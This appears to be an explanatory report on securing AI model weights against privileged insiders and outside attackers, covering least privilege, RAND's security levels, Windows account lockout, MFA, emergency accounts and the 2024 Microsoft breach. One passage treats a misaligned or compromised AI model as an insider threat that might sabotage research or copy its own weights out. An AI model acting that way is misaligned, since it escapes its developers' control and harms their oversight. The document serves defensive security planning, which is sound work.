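# Privileged accounts and security exemptions for staff who hold AI model weights

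## Privileged accounts, model weights and the meaning of an exemption

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that determine how a model behaves, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The engineers who run the servers holding these weights need unusual powers to restart machines, move very large files and repair the login system when it breaks. Employers and software makers have often relaxed, for such engineers, the login and access rules that other staff must follow, because a rule that locks out the only person able to fix an outage makes the outage longer. But the relaxed rules also help an intruder who takes over an engineer's account, or an engineer who turns against the company.

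Access control has three parts. Authentication checks that the person asking for access is who they claim to be, usually with a password, a physical key or both. Authorisation determines what that person may then do, such as read one file or start another program. Audit means keeping records of what they did, and reading them. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, uses the word "principal" for whatever receives an authorisation, and defines it as the unit of accountability. If five administrators share one login, the login is the principal, and the records will not show which of the five used it.

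A privileged account is one that can change security settings, grant access to others, or reach assets ordinary users cannot. On Windows the usual example is Administrator, which can install software, create accounts and take ownership of other people's files. On Unix and Linux it is root, which bypasses most of the operating system's permission checks. In a cloud service, the tenant administrator controls one customer's whole area and can typically reset colleagues' login methods and assign roles, including administrator roles.

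The power to grant access matters as much as the power to read. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, finding out whether a user named O'Hara could ever read a file means checking whether O'Hara has permission, then whether O'Hara can change the permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. An administrator with no listed right to open the weights may be able to gain it with two commands, so a company that counts only the names on the weights' access list will undercount the people who can reach them.

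### Why copied weights differ from most stolen data

A bank can make stolen card numbers useless by cancelling them, and a company can reset leaked passwords, but a developer cannot disable a copied model. In its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly. The count rests on press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

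Stolen weights also give the thief a working model without the computing power, data and research talent needed to produce one. RAND cited training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) puts the research investment that weights now embody in the billions. Running a copy takes much less. According to RAND, a thief needs computing power, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) at the time, and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves.

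A developer cannot supervise how a thief uses stolen weights. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, explains that a developer's monitoring covers the service through which customers reach the model, so it does not cover a copy running elsewhere. The thief can also use further training to remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model. The law adds little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) examines weights that Meta published under a licence prohibiting military use. Users allegedly put the models to military use anyway, and the paper concludes that legal protections give little practical security once weights are public. A thief has even less reason to respect a licence, having never accepted one.

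When Rodriguez suggested that a stolen model soon falls behind because the field moves fast, Nevo answered that how much this matters depends on the threat. In a race between countries, the model's age matters, although a theft might still save the thief years. If the worry is that someone will use the model to do something terrible, the danger remains even if the original company has a better model a few months later. This last point seems right for models with dangerous abilities that nobody else offers, but it is weaker where anyone can download an equivalent. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) likewise allows Google to lower the security it recommends for a model whose capabilities do not differ meaningfully from those of less protected public models.

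The size of model weights favours the defender. A frontier model's files run to terabytes, which RAND reasoned makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or prevent. Because an engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not its weights, rules on what privileged staff may do with the files can help prevent theft.

### Who holds privilege over the weights

Infrastructure engineers run the machines and the storage. Security engineers run the login systems, the encryption keys and the logs, which gives them power over the controls themselves. Researchers are a third group, and a large one. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft written with security staff from several AI companies, lists four kinds of work that require direct access to weights: training, inference (running the model to get outputs), fine-tuning, and mechanistic interpretability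 (studying a model's internal workings). These cover much of what a research department does, but the systems doing the work can have access without each researcher having it. RAND pointed out that most uses do not require unrestricted read access to the full weights and can go through an interface that resists copying.

Executives seldom need the weights for their own work. Their privilege is that they can tell someone else to grant access, and a junior administrator may find that hard to refuse. RAND's more demanding benchmarks address this problem with a security team that has the authority to resist pressure from other parts of the organisation, and with vetting of investors and others in positions of influence.

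Some people with privileged access work for other companies. An AI developer that rents its computing power depends on the cloud provider's administrators, who control the buildings, the hardware and often the software on which the developer's own software runs. RAND lists vendors with access to information as one route by which an attacker could reach the weights. If a developer lets a customer run the model on the customer's premises, the customer's administrators also have privileged access.

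Software acts on behalf of all these people. A service account is used by a program rather than a person, and that program may now be an AI agent. Gekker and colleagues describe companies deploying agents with access to infrastructure and tools and the authority to make decisions. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned or compromised model as a distinct form of insider threat, since it might sabotage research or copy its own weights out. Their first draft has no measures specific to that threat, but they expect the defences against hostile states to protect against much of it.

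The experts whom RAND consulted agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Nevo gave the argument for small numbers in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. Nevo doubted that a chief executive could find 50 employees and be 98% sure of each one. Even then, if all 50 could read the full weights, the chance that at least one would leak them is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With 20 people, it is about 33%.

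The 98% is an invented figure used for illustration, not an estimate of the real risk. The formula also assumes that the 50 people decide independently and that any one of them can carry out the theft alone. The calculation still shows why "we trust our people" is a poor reason for an exemption, because a company can trust each person highly and still have little reason to trust the group as a whole. The assumptions suggest that a company can reduce the risk by giving fewer people access or by preventing any one person with valid access from taking the file alone.

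### Least privilege

The oldest relevant principle comes from the same 1975 tutorial, in which Saltzer and Schroeder held that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer had published a version a year earlier, in an article on the Multics operating system. That version, reproduced in lecture slides by Seamons (2017), refers to "every privileged user", so the principle applied to administrators from the start.

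Saltzer and Schroeder's two main reasons for narrow privileges were that they limit the damage from an accident or error and reduce the number of programs to examine after a misuse. Neither reason depends on suspecting anybody. An honest engineer who mistypes a command does less harm from a narrow account than from a broad one.

They also argued that access rules should refuse by default and list what is permitted, a principle that bears more directly on exemptions. When such a rule contains a mistake, it usually refuses someone who should have access, and that person complains. A mistake in a rule that allows everything except what it lists usually lets someone in, and it may go unnoticed. Exemptions tend to fail in this second way. If an administrator changes jobs but stays on a list of accounts that may skip a login check, nothing stops working, so nobody reports the error.

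Least privilege only partly answers the opening question. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. A design that violates one deserves careful review, which may find the violation unimportant. On that reading, an exemption is permissible, but whoever wants it has to justify it. Least privilege is also limited to authorisation. It covers how much power the engineer should have, but not how strictly the company should check that the person using that power is really the engineer.

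### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study also supplied the scale that AI companies use to describe how well they protect weights. It has five security levels, each a set of measures meant to stop stronger attackers than the level before. SL1 addresses amateurs, and SL2 addresses professional hackers making opportunistic attempts with moderate effort. SL3 addresses cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 the standard operations of leading state-backed groups, and SL5 the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND judged SL5 out of reach at the time. The study presented the benchmarks as guidelines rather than requirements.

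Companies still refer to RAND's security levels, though loosely. Google uses them in the framework it published in April 2026, and adds a "Security Level 2+" with further measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders who do not work for a state. It aims for security "generally aligned" with each RAND level, by which it means RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) called that qualifier vague in an earlier version, and Google has kept it. This matters for privileged staff because RAND's study lists least privilege as a concrete measure, at SL1, so a company that cites SL2 as a goal in Google's sense has not promised to apply it.

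### Four meanings of "exemption"

An engineer who can read the weights because the job requires it has privilege. That engineer has an exemption only if a control that applies to others does not apply to them. People use "exemption" for several different arrangements, which call for different remedies.

Some exemptions come with the software. For many years, Microsoft exempted the built-in Administrator account on Windows from account lockout, which temporarily blocks logins after a set number of failed attempts. A company that installs such a product gets the exemption without choosing it, and may not know it exists.

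Other exemptions rest on written policy. The American government's catalogue of security controls, on which Thiergart and colleagues build, calls for organisations to screen people before granting them access. The draft standard still allows provisional access during vetting, provided the organisation applies compensating controls, meaning substitute safeguards. Such an exemption is a deliberate decision with a condition attached, and an auditor can later check whether the organisation met that condition.

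An informally tolerated exemption leaves no such record. Suppose a team leader knows that an engineer keeps an administrator password in a notes file, and allows it because the engineer is good and the team is busy. Cases like this rarely become public. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) would reveal some of them by having developers include in their risk reports any instance of employees or contractors disregarding security protocols, whether or not anyone established malicious intent. Saltzer and Schroeder would probably have looked at the rule as well as the engineer, since they held that people apply protections routinely only when the protections are easy to use.

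In the last arrangement, a threat-model exclusion, whoever sets a security standard does not claim that it will stop a given kind of attacker. This does not exempt anyone from the standard's rules. RAND left insiders out of the threat model for SL2, while calling them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level, and Anthropic has likewise excluded some insiders from the threat model of one of its standards. Staff at an SL2 company must still follow the rules. The SL2 benchmark includes everything in SL1, such as least privilege and multifactor authentication (login that needs two kinds of proof), and adds logging of all sensitive interactions with the weights. These controls apply to engineers, but nobody promises that they will be enough to stop an engineer who decides to steal the weights.

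Companies' own wording can be unclear about insiders. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve companies' policies, describes weight security as measures to prevent access by "unauthorized actors". The engineer who runs the servers is an authorised actor, and the definition does not settle whether the phrase covers that engineer when they use valid access for a purpose nobody approved.

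## Password rules and account lockout for administrators

Account lockout slows down programs that try one password after another and would otherwise eventually find a weak one. The built-in Administrator account, which Windows long exempted from lockout, was an obvious target because attackers could expect to find it on any Windows machine.

### How lockout works

Windows counts the failed logins to each account. *Configuring Account Lockout* (Margosis, 2014), written for Microsoft's customers, describes three settings that control when an account locks and for how long. The threshold is the number of failures that triggers a lock. The duration is how many minutes the lock lasts, and zero keeps the account locked until an administrator unlocks it. The reset window is how many minutes must pass after a failure before the counter returns to zero. A successful login also resets the counter.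 During a lock, Windows refuses even the correct password, so an attacker who guesses it can't tell that it was correct.

Suppose a company locks an account for ten minutes after ten failed logins and clears the failure count after ten minutes. If an engineer mistypes a password four times and then gets it right, the count returns to zero. A guessing program that fails ten times in a few seconds must wait ten minutes for its next ten tries. A program that stops after nine guesses and waits for the count to clear can make 1,296 guesses a day without ever locking the account, so a security team that watches only for lockouts will miss it.

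Many lockouts happen without an attacker, because people forget their passwords or because phones and programs keep submitting an old saved password after its owner has changed it. Margosis noted that someone can lock an account in seconds by holding down the Enter key at a locked workstation. Accidental lockouts have made it hard for Microsoft to settle on a threshold. It recommended allowing 50 failures for Windows 7 and 5 for Windows 8, then raised the number to 10 in 2014 after its support engineers had seen many accidental lockouts. Munck (2025), in *Windows Server 2025, security baseline*, announced a cut to 3. A company has to apply these recommendations itself. On a Windows domain, a group of computers and accounts under common management, Microsoft's *Account lockout threshold* gives the default as zero, which means accounts are never locked out.

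### The built-in Administrator account

Windows tracks each account by a security identifier, a long number that stays the same when someone renames the account. The built-in Administrator account's identifier always ends in 500. Microsoft's *Accounts*, a reference page for Windows versions up to 8.1, warned that this account never locked, no matter how many logins failed. Renaming it gave little protection, because some tools can log in by identifier. Other members of the Administrators group could be locked out, including an engineer with a personal administrator account.

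The page suggested disabling the built-in administrator account, but this could make repairs harder, because if a machine then lost its trusted connection to the domain and had no other local administrator, someone had to restart it in safe mode to fix it. By default, Windows disabled the account on desktop computers and left it enabled on servers, where a company would keep model weights.

In support note KB5020282, Microsoft ranked password guessing among the top three ways of attacking Windows computers. It acknowledged that an attacker could make unlimited guesses at the built-in administrator account through Remote Desktop, the Windows service for controlling a machine over a network. Microsoft's update of 11 October 2022 added a setting called "Allow Administrator account lockout", and the company recommended locking the account for ten minutes after ten failed attempts in a ten-minute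 window.

Windows turned the new setting on by default only on computers that already had the October 2022 update when they were first set up. A server installed in September 2022 and updated in October kept the old behaviour until an administrator changed the policy. Administrators can still switch the setting off on any machine. The lockout also applies only to network logins, so someone using the machine's own keyboard and screen can log in while it lasts.

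Lockout works differently for the Administrator account of a whole domain, which can still log in after being marked as locked. Krause (2017) investigated this in *Built-In Administrator Account Lockout* after a customer's security scanner set off lockout alerts for the account. The domain controller, the server that checks logins for the domain, marked the account as locked but did not enforce the lock. A wrong password produced an ordinary failure message, while the correct one let the user in and cleared the lock. The security team therefore got an alert, but an attacker could keep guessing passwords. A flag in the domain's password settings makes the lock effective for network logins, though Krause advised against changing it.

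The 2022 update brought the same flag to local accounts, and its new default covers only those. The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit that publishes configuration checklists, makes the same distinction. *CIS Windows Server 2012 R2 MS L1 v3.0.0*, the security firm Tenable's version of one such checklist, labels the Administrator lockout setting "MS only", meaning that it applies to member servers but not domain controllers. A domain's Administrator account therefore has a weaker default than a local one, although it is more powerful. Whoever controls it can reset other people's passwords and add accounts to the groups that may open the weights.

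### What lockout adds to weak and strong passwords

*Picking AI's brain*, a summary of a RAND study by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists password guessing and cracking among the 38 routes to model weights that RAND identified. How much an attacker gains from unlimited guessing depends on the password.

A lockout limit of ten tries every ten minutes allows 1,440 tries a day, so an attacker would need about 694 days to try one million common passwords. Without lockout, at an assumed 100 tries a second, the same list takes 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. The table applies the same calculation to the thresholds that Microsoft has recommended over the years.

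| Limit on one account | Guesses a day | Time to try one million passwords |
|---|---|---|
| None, at 100 tries a second | 8,640,000 | 2.8 hours |
| 50 failures, 15-minute lock (Windows 7 advice) | 4,800 | 208 days |
| 10 failures, 10-minute lock (2022 advice for the built-in Administrator) | 1,440 | 694 days |
| 10 failures, 15-minute lock (2014 advice) | 960 | 1,042 days |
| 3 failures, 15-minute lock (Windows Server 2025 advice) | 288 | 3,472 days |

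These times overstate the protection lockout gives, because attackers try the most common passwords first. If an administrator's password is among the thousand most common, the ten-minute rule delays its discovery by less than 17 hours, and the three-failure rule by about three and a half days. That gives a security team time to notice the failed logins and act, but it only delays the break-in if nobody is monitoring them.

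A strong password with 60 bits of entropy is a random choice among 2^60 possibilities, or about 1.15 × 10^18. Ten random characters from a standard keyboard are slightly stronger. At 100 tries a second, an attacker needs about 180 million years to get through half the possibilities. The ten-minute rule raises that to about a trillion years, which makes no practical difference. Lockout therefore slows attacks on weak passwords considerably, but exempting an account with a strong random password adds almost no risk that someone will guess it at the login prompt.

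Margosis's 2014 article overstated the value of lockout when it said that, without it, an attacker could test every combination of eight or fewer characters in a very short time. A standard keyboard allows about 6.6 × 10^15 combinations of eight characters, and testing them all at 100 tries a second would take two million years. The claim fits a different attack, in which a thief has stolen the file of hashed (scrambled) passwords and tests guesses on the thief's own computers. At an assumed ten billion guesses a second, every eight-character password can be found within eight days and every 60-bit password within four years. Lockout has no effect on this attack because the thief never uses the login prompt. It also doesn't help when an attacker has tricked an engineer into revealing a password, because the first attempt succeeds.

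The old Windows lockout exemption was most dangerous on machines where an administrator had chosen a password that was easy to remember. A company cannot easily tell which of its machines have such passwords unless software generated the passwords.

### The case for exempting administrators

Lockout lets anyone who can reach a login prompt and knows an account's name lock that account. Margosis pointed out that it makes little difference whether the threshold is 5 or 50, because a program can send that many wrong passwords to many accounts almost at once. A short lock does not solve the problem, since the attacker can lock each account again as soon as it reopens. Under the ten-minute rule, about one failed login a minute keeps an account locked indefinitely.

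Locking out administrators can do more harm than lost working time. An intruder who is already copying files could lock out the people who would stop the copying. If the company has set the lockout duration to zero, only an administrator can release a lock, so once every administrator is locked out, nobody can. This risk is serious and probably explains why the exemption from lockout lasted so long. A company does need at least one way in that an attacker cannot close, but it has several ways to provide one without giving strangers unlimited guesses at the most powerful account on the machine.

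Throttling slows login attempts without locking the account. The US standards agency NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) suggest a test that automated programs tend to fail, or a wait after each failure that grows from 30 seconds to as much as an hour. Munck recommends a fixed two-second delay after a failed login to Windows file sharing. An attacker guessing once every two seconds can try a million passwords in about 23 days, so a short fixed delay protects a weak password much less than lockout does. It protects even less if the attacker can open many connections at once. A growing delay protects better, but it can effectively lock an engineer out for an hour during an outage.

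Another option is to block the address that the wrong passwords come from, so the engineer can still log in from elsewhere. NIST includes the user's network address among the signals a login system may use to tell an attacker from the real user. An attacker with many machines can get around a simple block. If 10,000 addresses each get ten tries every ten minutes, together they can try all the million passwords in under two hours. Blocking can also shut out a whole office that shares one address if a single infected laptop there starts guessing. Address blocking is a useful addition to a limit on the account, but a poor substitute for one.

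Barring remote login deals with the problem more directly, because a remote attacker cannot send wrong passwords to an account that accepts logins only at the console. Microsoft's *Appendix D*, its guidance on the domain Administrator account, recommends blocking network and Remote Desktop logins to that account, requiring a smart card, and sending an alert whenever anyone uses it. Microsoft reserves the account for setting up the domain and for disaster recovery. It used to recommend disabling the account, but withdrew the advice because no other account can log in when the Global Catalog, part of the directory service, is unavailable.

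The drawback is that somebody may have to walk up to a domain controller or reach it through another account. Physical access is harder for an AI developer whose servers are in a cloud provider's building. Microsoft also warns that applying the restrictions across the whole domain can make the account unusable even in a disaster. The 2022 change to local accounts is similar but milder, since password guessing over the network can lock the account, but someone at the keyboard can still log in.

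If an administrator forgets a password and gets locked out, a second administrator can unlock the account. But an attacker who learns both account names can lock both, unless the second account cannot be locked by wrong passwords sent over the network. A system can get a similar result with one account by offering another way to log in. An optional part of the American government's control catalogue, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, lets a user who has reached the limit on failed attempts switch to a different login factor with its own limit. An engineer locked out by a stranger's guesses could then use a hardware key. Emergency accounts, kept for use when normal logins fail, serve the same purpose.

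Margosis identified one case in which turning lockout off is the right choice. When a company requires a smart card for an account, Windows can replace the password with a random value that nobody knows. Guessing the password is then hopeless, so lockout can only help an attacker cause disruption. This exemption depends on how the account logs in, not on the owner's seniority, so a chief executive with a memorable password does not qualify.

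Administrator accounts that accept passwords over the network should have a limit on failed login attempts. So that administrators can keep working if those accounts are locked, at least one account should be reachable only by a route that password guessers can't use.

### Limits on failed logins in current standards

The 2025 revision of NIST's guidelines, SP 800-63B-4, allows at most 100 failed attempts in a row. The system must then disable the password, and the user has to register a new one. Agencies may set a lower limit. NIST says the limit balances the chance of a lucky guess against the trouble of recovering accounts. For example, 100 guesses at a six-digit one-time code succeed once in 10,000 cases.

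An attacker can wait out a ten-minute lock but not this limit. However, NIST also recommends resetting the count when the real user logs in. If an engineer logs in every day, a careful attacker could therefore make 99 guesses a day. At that rate, trying the whole million-password list would take about 28 years.

Control AC-7 in the NIST SP 800-53 catalogue covers failed logins. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists it in the baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. AC-7 requires a limit on consecutive failures but lets the organisation choose the number, the period and what happens at the limit. myctrl.tools lists the options as a timed lock, a lock that an administrator must release, a delay before the next attempt, a notice to an administrator, or some other action. A company can therefore comply without locking its administrators out, provided that reaching the limit triggers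 some other action. AC-7's guidance applies to local as well as network logins, so a company that relies on the open console in Windows should at least have failed logins there trigger an alert.

CIS recommends applying lockout to the built-in administrator account because this makes a password-guessing attack less likely to succeed (Tenable, *1.2.3 Ensure 'Allow Administrator account lockout' is set to 'Enabled'*). The CIS server checklist sets a threshold of five or fewer failed attempts and a lockout of at least 15 minutes. The US Department of Defense's rules for Windows Server 2025 allow no more than three failed attempts, and inspectors must record a threshold of zero as a fault (STIG Viewer, 2026).

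A limit of three failed attempts can allow more guesses than NIST's limit of 100. If the account unlocks after 15 minutes, an attacker can make 288 guesses a day, whereas NIST's rule stops the guessing after 100 unless the real user logs in. A company that reports its threshold therefore needs to say what happens when the threshold is reached and what resets the count.

### Password length and rotation

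NIST's password rules no longer match what many employees are used to. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a chapter of NIST's 2025 guidelines, requires at least 15 characters for a password that is the only login factor, and at least 8 if the user must also supply another factor. Systems must not require a mixture of letters, numbers and symbols, or make people change passwords on a schedule. They must force a change when there is evidence that someone else has obtained the password, and must check each new password against a blocklist of common and leaked ones.

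The blocklist of common passwords relies on the limit on failed logins. NIST advises making the list long enough to cover the passwords an attacker would probably try before reaching the limit, and sees little benefit in making it much longer. That reasoning fails for an account without a limit. If an administrator picks the 200,000th most common password and the blocklist allows it, an attacker limited to 100 guesses will almost certainly miss it, but one making 100 guesses a second will find it in about 33 minutes. A company that exempts administrators from lockout would need stricter password rules for them than for everyone else.

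RAND published its password requirements in 2024, a year before NIST's revision. Its SL1 requirements include a minimum length, "often 8 characters", and complexity rules such as a number and mixed capitals. The length matches NIST's figure for a password used with a second factor, which SL1 also requires for sensitive access. The complexity rules now conflict with NIST's, and weak passwords such as "Password1" satisfy them.

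At SL2, RAND's example rules call for at least 60 bits of entropy, a change every several months, and no use of the owner's name. Sixty bits is ample protection against guessing at a login prompt. But entropy depends on how someone produced the password, so a checking program cannot measure it from the password alone. A password that looks complicated may be a song lyric with a digit on the end. The rule is therefore reliable only when software generates the password. At SL4, RAND explicitly requires this, with at least 128 bits from a strong random generator, or about 20 random keyboard characters. That is enough to defeat a thief who has stolen the hashed passwords and can test guesses against them without limit.

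RAND's SL1 and SL2 benchmarks set no limit on failed logins, although SL1 includes software that can report lockouts and suspicious attempts. A company could therefore meet the SL2 benchmark and still have an old Windows server whose Administrator account accepts unlimited guesses. SL3 adds a limit by including the measures in NIST SP 800-171, a standard for government contractors. That standard's rule on failed logins, shown in CSF Tools' *03.01.08*, offers nearly the same choices as AC-7.

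The advice to change passwords every several months is out of date. A company that requires this at SL2 breaks NIST's 2025 rule. RAND offered rotation only as an example, so a company can drop it without necessarily losing its claim to SL2. The CIS server checklist still sets a maximum password age of 365 days, so an auditor who works from it may ask for rotation. NIST has the better argument where people choose their own passwords, because people who must keep changing a password tend to make small, predictable alterations. Rotation does almost nothing to protect a random 60-bit password against guessing, because an attacker making 100 tries a second has about one chance in 730 million of finding it in six months.

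Changing a password helps if someone has stolen it without the company noticing, because the stolen copy stops working. But a change every few months may come too late to protect model weights, since a thief may need only a few days of access to copy them. Windows offers a faster method for administrator accounts. Munck describes settings in its Local Administrator Password Solution that reset a managed account's password after someone uses it, following a grace period the company chooses. Software makes the change, so the engineer doesn't have to invent or remember a new password.

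## Second login factors and emergency accounts

A limit on failed logins cannot stop an attacker who already has the password, so companies also require multifactor authentication (MFA) on valuable systems. Privileged staff have often been exempt from MFA for the same reason they were exempt from lockout. A lost phone or a broken login service might keep out the one person who can repair the system.

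### Why a security key resists phishing

In a phishing attack, someone tricks a user into logging in through a fake site. Suppose an engineer follows an emailed link to a copy of the company's login page and types a password. The attacker's software enters the password on the real site, which texts a code to the engineer's phone. The engineer types the code into the fake page too, and seconds later the software enters it on the real one. Both the password and the code are correct, so the real site cannot distinguish the attacker from the engineer. An attacker can also get the texted code directly by persuading the phone company to move the engineer's number to another SIM card.

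Attackers don't need much skill to get past common forms of MFA. RAND cited reports of a phishing service that defeats them and costs 400 dollars a month. A user can be tricked into typing a code from an authenticator app into a fake page, just as with a texted code. In the 2022 breach of Uber, the attacker got past an authentication app by deceiving the user, then used the stolen login to run code on other machines.

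A security key is a small device that holds a secret number, called a private key, for each site where its owner has registered it. The site keeps a matching public key, which can check the private key's signatures but cannot produce them. At login, the site sends a random number, the browser adds the address of the page the user is visiting, and the device signs both once its owner touches it. On a fake page, the browser supplies the fake address, for which the device holds no private key. An engineer fooled by the page still has no code to give away. The private key also never leaves the device, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft admits SMS and voice MFA can’t stop AI attacks* (2026).

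These login secrets are called passkeys and are based on the FIDO2 standard. Some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync between a person's devices through a service such as iCloud Keychain. Syncing is convenient but makes the passkey depend on an account that the employer may not control. According to Windows Latest, Microsoft steers administrators towards passkeys that stay on one device.

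Training staff to spot fake pages is a weak substitute. ITPro's *Passkeys will soon be the default authentication method in Microsoft Entra ID* reports that Microsoft found up to 54% of recipients click the links in AI-assisted phishing campaigns, compared with about 12% in traditional ones. Even at 12%, if 20 administrators each receive one message and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.88^20, or about 92%.

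A security key doesn't block every attack. After a login, the site gives the browser a temporary token so the user doesn't have to log in again for every page, and malicious software on the laptop can steal that token. If the account also accepts texted codes as a fallback, an attacker will target those instead. The key also doesn't stop an owner who intends to steal the weights, because that person can touch it when prompted.

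### What SL2 requires

RAND's SL1 benchmark accepts texted codes and authenticator apps as second factors. SL2 requires a hardware security key for what RAND calls sensitive interactions: direct access to the weights, to code that can reach them, or to any code or configuration that affects the system's security. An administrator who can change who has access to the weights therefore needs a key, even if they never open the weights themselves.

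SL2 also requires people to use the key either for every sensitive interaction or for any action once a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. Under the 60-second rule, someone who worked on the weights for eight hours without a break would touch the key up to 480 times. A company could reasonably respond to this burden by giving fewer people work that requires direct access.

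The short interval limits what an attacker can do with a stolen login token. If one touch in the morning lasted all day, an attacker who stole the token at ten o'clock could use it until evening. Under RAND's rule, the token stops working for sensitive actions within about a minute. Malicious software that stays on the laptop can still wait for the engineer's next touch and then send a malicious request.

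Microsoft says MFA can block more than 99.2% of account-compromise attacks. Most of these attacks are presumably automated and take little effort, so the figure is a poor guide to how MFA would fare against a group that spends weeks on one engineer at an AI company. Against that kind of attacker, the difference between a texted code and a hardware key matters a great deal.

### How emergency accounts work

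Strict login rules can lock out everyone who could fix the login system, so companies set up emergency accounts. In its guidance for Entra, its login service, Microsoft recommends that each customer have at least two emergency accounts with the role of Global Administrator, the most powerful in the system.

The guidance covers several kinds of failure. Many companies let a separate identity provider check their staff's passwords, and if it goes down, nobody who depends on it can log in. The phone network may fail when every administrator relies on it for texted codes, or the last Global Administrator may leave the company. Administrators can also become deadlocked if they all need approval before using their powers and the only people who could approve are in the same position.

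A badly edited access policy can also lock out every administrator, including those who would correct it. Entra customers write their own login rules, called Conditional Access policies, which might require a company laptop or a particular form of MFA. To guard against a lockout, Microsoft tells customers to leave emergency accounts out of any policy that could block or restrict a login.

Microsoft advises keeping the login devices in fireproof safes at separate sites and using a different login method from the one administrators use every day. The devices and accounts must not expire through disuse. Many companies automatically delete idle accounts, and an emergency account should be idle nearly all the time. Staff should test the accounts at least every 90 days and whenever the relevant people change, checking that the login works and sets off the alarm.

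After someone uses the emergency account, a review team has to find out whether this was a drill, a real emergency or misuse, and then read the logs to see what the person did. Because several people share the account, the company also needs a record of who opened the safe. Microsoft allows individual emergency accounts as an alternative, partly because they improve accountability.

According to *Emergency Accounts* by the security firm NVISO, companies typically used to protect these accounts with a long password, split among different executives and managers, and required no MFA. NVISO's newer method replaces the password with several hardware keys kept in different places. One person knows the combination of a safe and another knows the PIN of the key inside, so neither can log in alone. NVISO also suggests buying keys from two manufacturers, because researchers had recently found a flaw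 in a widely used brand.

An alarm on the account is useful only if someone can respond in time. NVISO found that the alert came about five minutes after a login. In that time, an intruder copying data at an assumed 10 gigabits a second could take 375 gigabytes, more than a third of a one-terabyte model. An alarm may therefore come too late to protect weights that the account can read directly, even if it is fast enough to catch someone changing the company's login settings.

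NVISO would add a rule that the account can log in only from the site where its key is kept. The rule would hamper a thief who took the key elsewhere, but it brings back the risk that Microsoft's advice is meant to avoid. If the office's network address changes and nobody updates the rule, the emergency account fails along with the others.

RAND was especially worried about emergency access. Experts told RAND that even in systems with several layers of defence, certain people may be able to obtain all the relevant encryption keys for administrative, legal or emergency reasons. This access bypasses many of the defences. The people who have it may work in a legal department rather than in engineering, and RAND thought some of them were easier to attack because they know less about technology.

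### The breach Microsoft disclosed in January 2024

An intrusion into Microsoft shows how much an attacker can gain from one forgotten account without MFA. The attack began in late November 2023, and Microsoft detected it roughly seven weeks later, on 12 January 2024. Microsoft (2024) disclosed it a week after that and attributed it to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments identify as Russia's foreign intelligence service.

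Microsoft (2024) explains that the group began with password spraying, which means trying a few likely passwords on each of several accounts. The attackers limited the number of accounts and attempts so that failed logins would not get them blocked. They also sent their traffic through many home internet addresses that ordinary people were using too.

One of the guesses succeeded on an old account in a test tenant, an area separate from Microsoft's production systems. The account had no MFA, so the password was enough. The intruders then found and took over an old test application that had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment. They created more applications and a new user account to approve those applications' access to the corporate environment. Then they used the old test application to grant the new ones a role that gives access to mailboxes in Microsoft's email service.

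According to Microsoft, the group read a very small percentage of corporate email accounts, including some belonging to senior leaders and to security and legal staff. It seems at first to have been looking for what Microsoft knew about Midnight Blizzard. In January, Microsoft reported no evidence that the group had reached source code, production systems or AI systems. Dissent's *Update on Microsoft Actions Following Attack by Nation State Actor Midnight Blizzard* (2024) reproduces a March statement in which Microsoft said that the group was using information from the stolen emails to seek further access, and had reached some source code repositories and internal systems.

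MFA would probably have stopped the attack at the first account, because a guessed password would not have been enough to log in. The missing second factor let the intruders in, but the damage came from the test application's permissions in the corporate environment. An application can't confirm a login with a phone or security key, so a company that requires MFA of every engineer could still lose its weights through an old program with too much access.

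The account was old, and nothing in Microsoft's description suggests that anyone had decided to exempt a senior administrator. Microsoft noted that its rules would have required MFA if the same team had set up the test tenant in 2024. The company promised to apply its standards to older systems "even when these changes might cause disruption to existing business processes". In May 2024 it described enforcing MFA by default across more than a million of its own tenants, including those used for tests and demonstrations, and it repeated the figure that August when it announced a similar requirement for customers.

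### From exempting emergency accounts to requiring MFA

Microsoft's earlier advice, in *Create and manage emergency access accounts*, was that companies requiring MFA of every administrator should exclude their emergency accounts from that requirement and set up a different mechanism for them. Companies were also to exempt at least one account from all Conditional Access policies. According to NVISO, many companies protected their emergency accounts with a password alone, although Microsoft's advice did not call for that.

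In October 2024 Microsoft began requiring MFA for anyone who viewed or changed settings on the administration websites for Azure (its cloud service), Entra and Intune (its device-management service). The requirement covers emergency accounts and test tenants, and customers cannot opt out. Microsoft reported that by March 2025 it was enforcing the requirement for Azure site logins in every Azure tenant. It began gradually enforcing MFA on the Microsoft 365 administration site in February 2025 and fully enforced it from 9 February 2026, according to Techzine's *Microsoft requires MFA for Microsoft 365 admin center* (2026).

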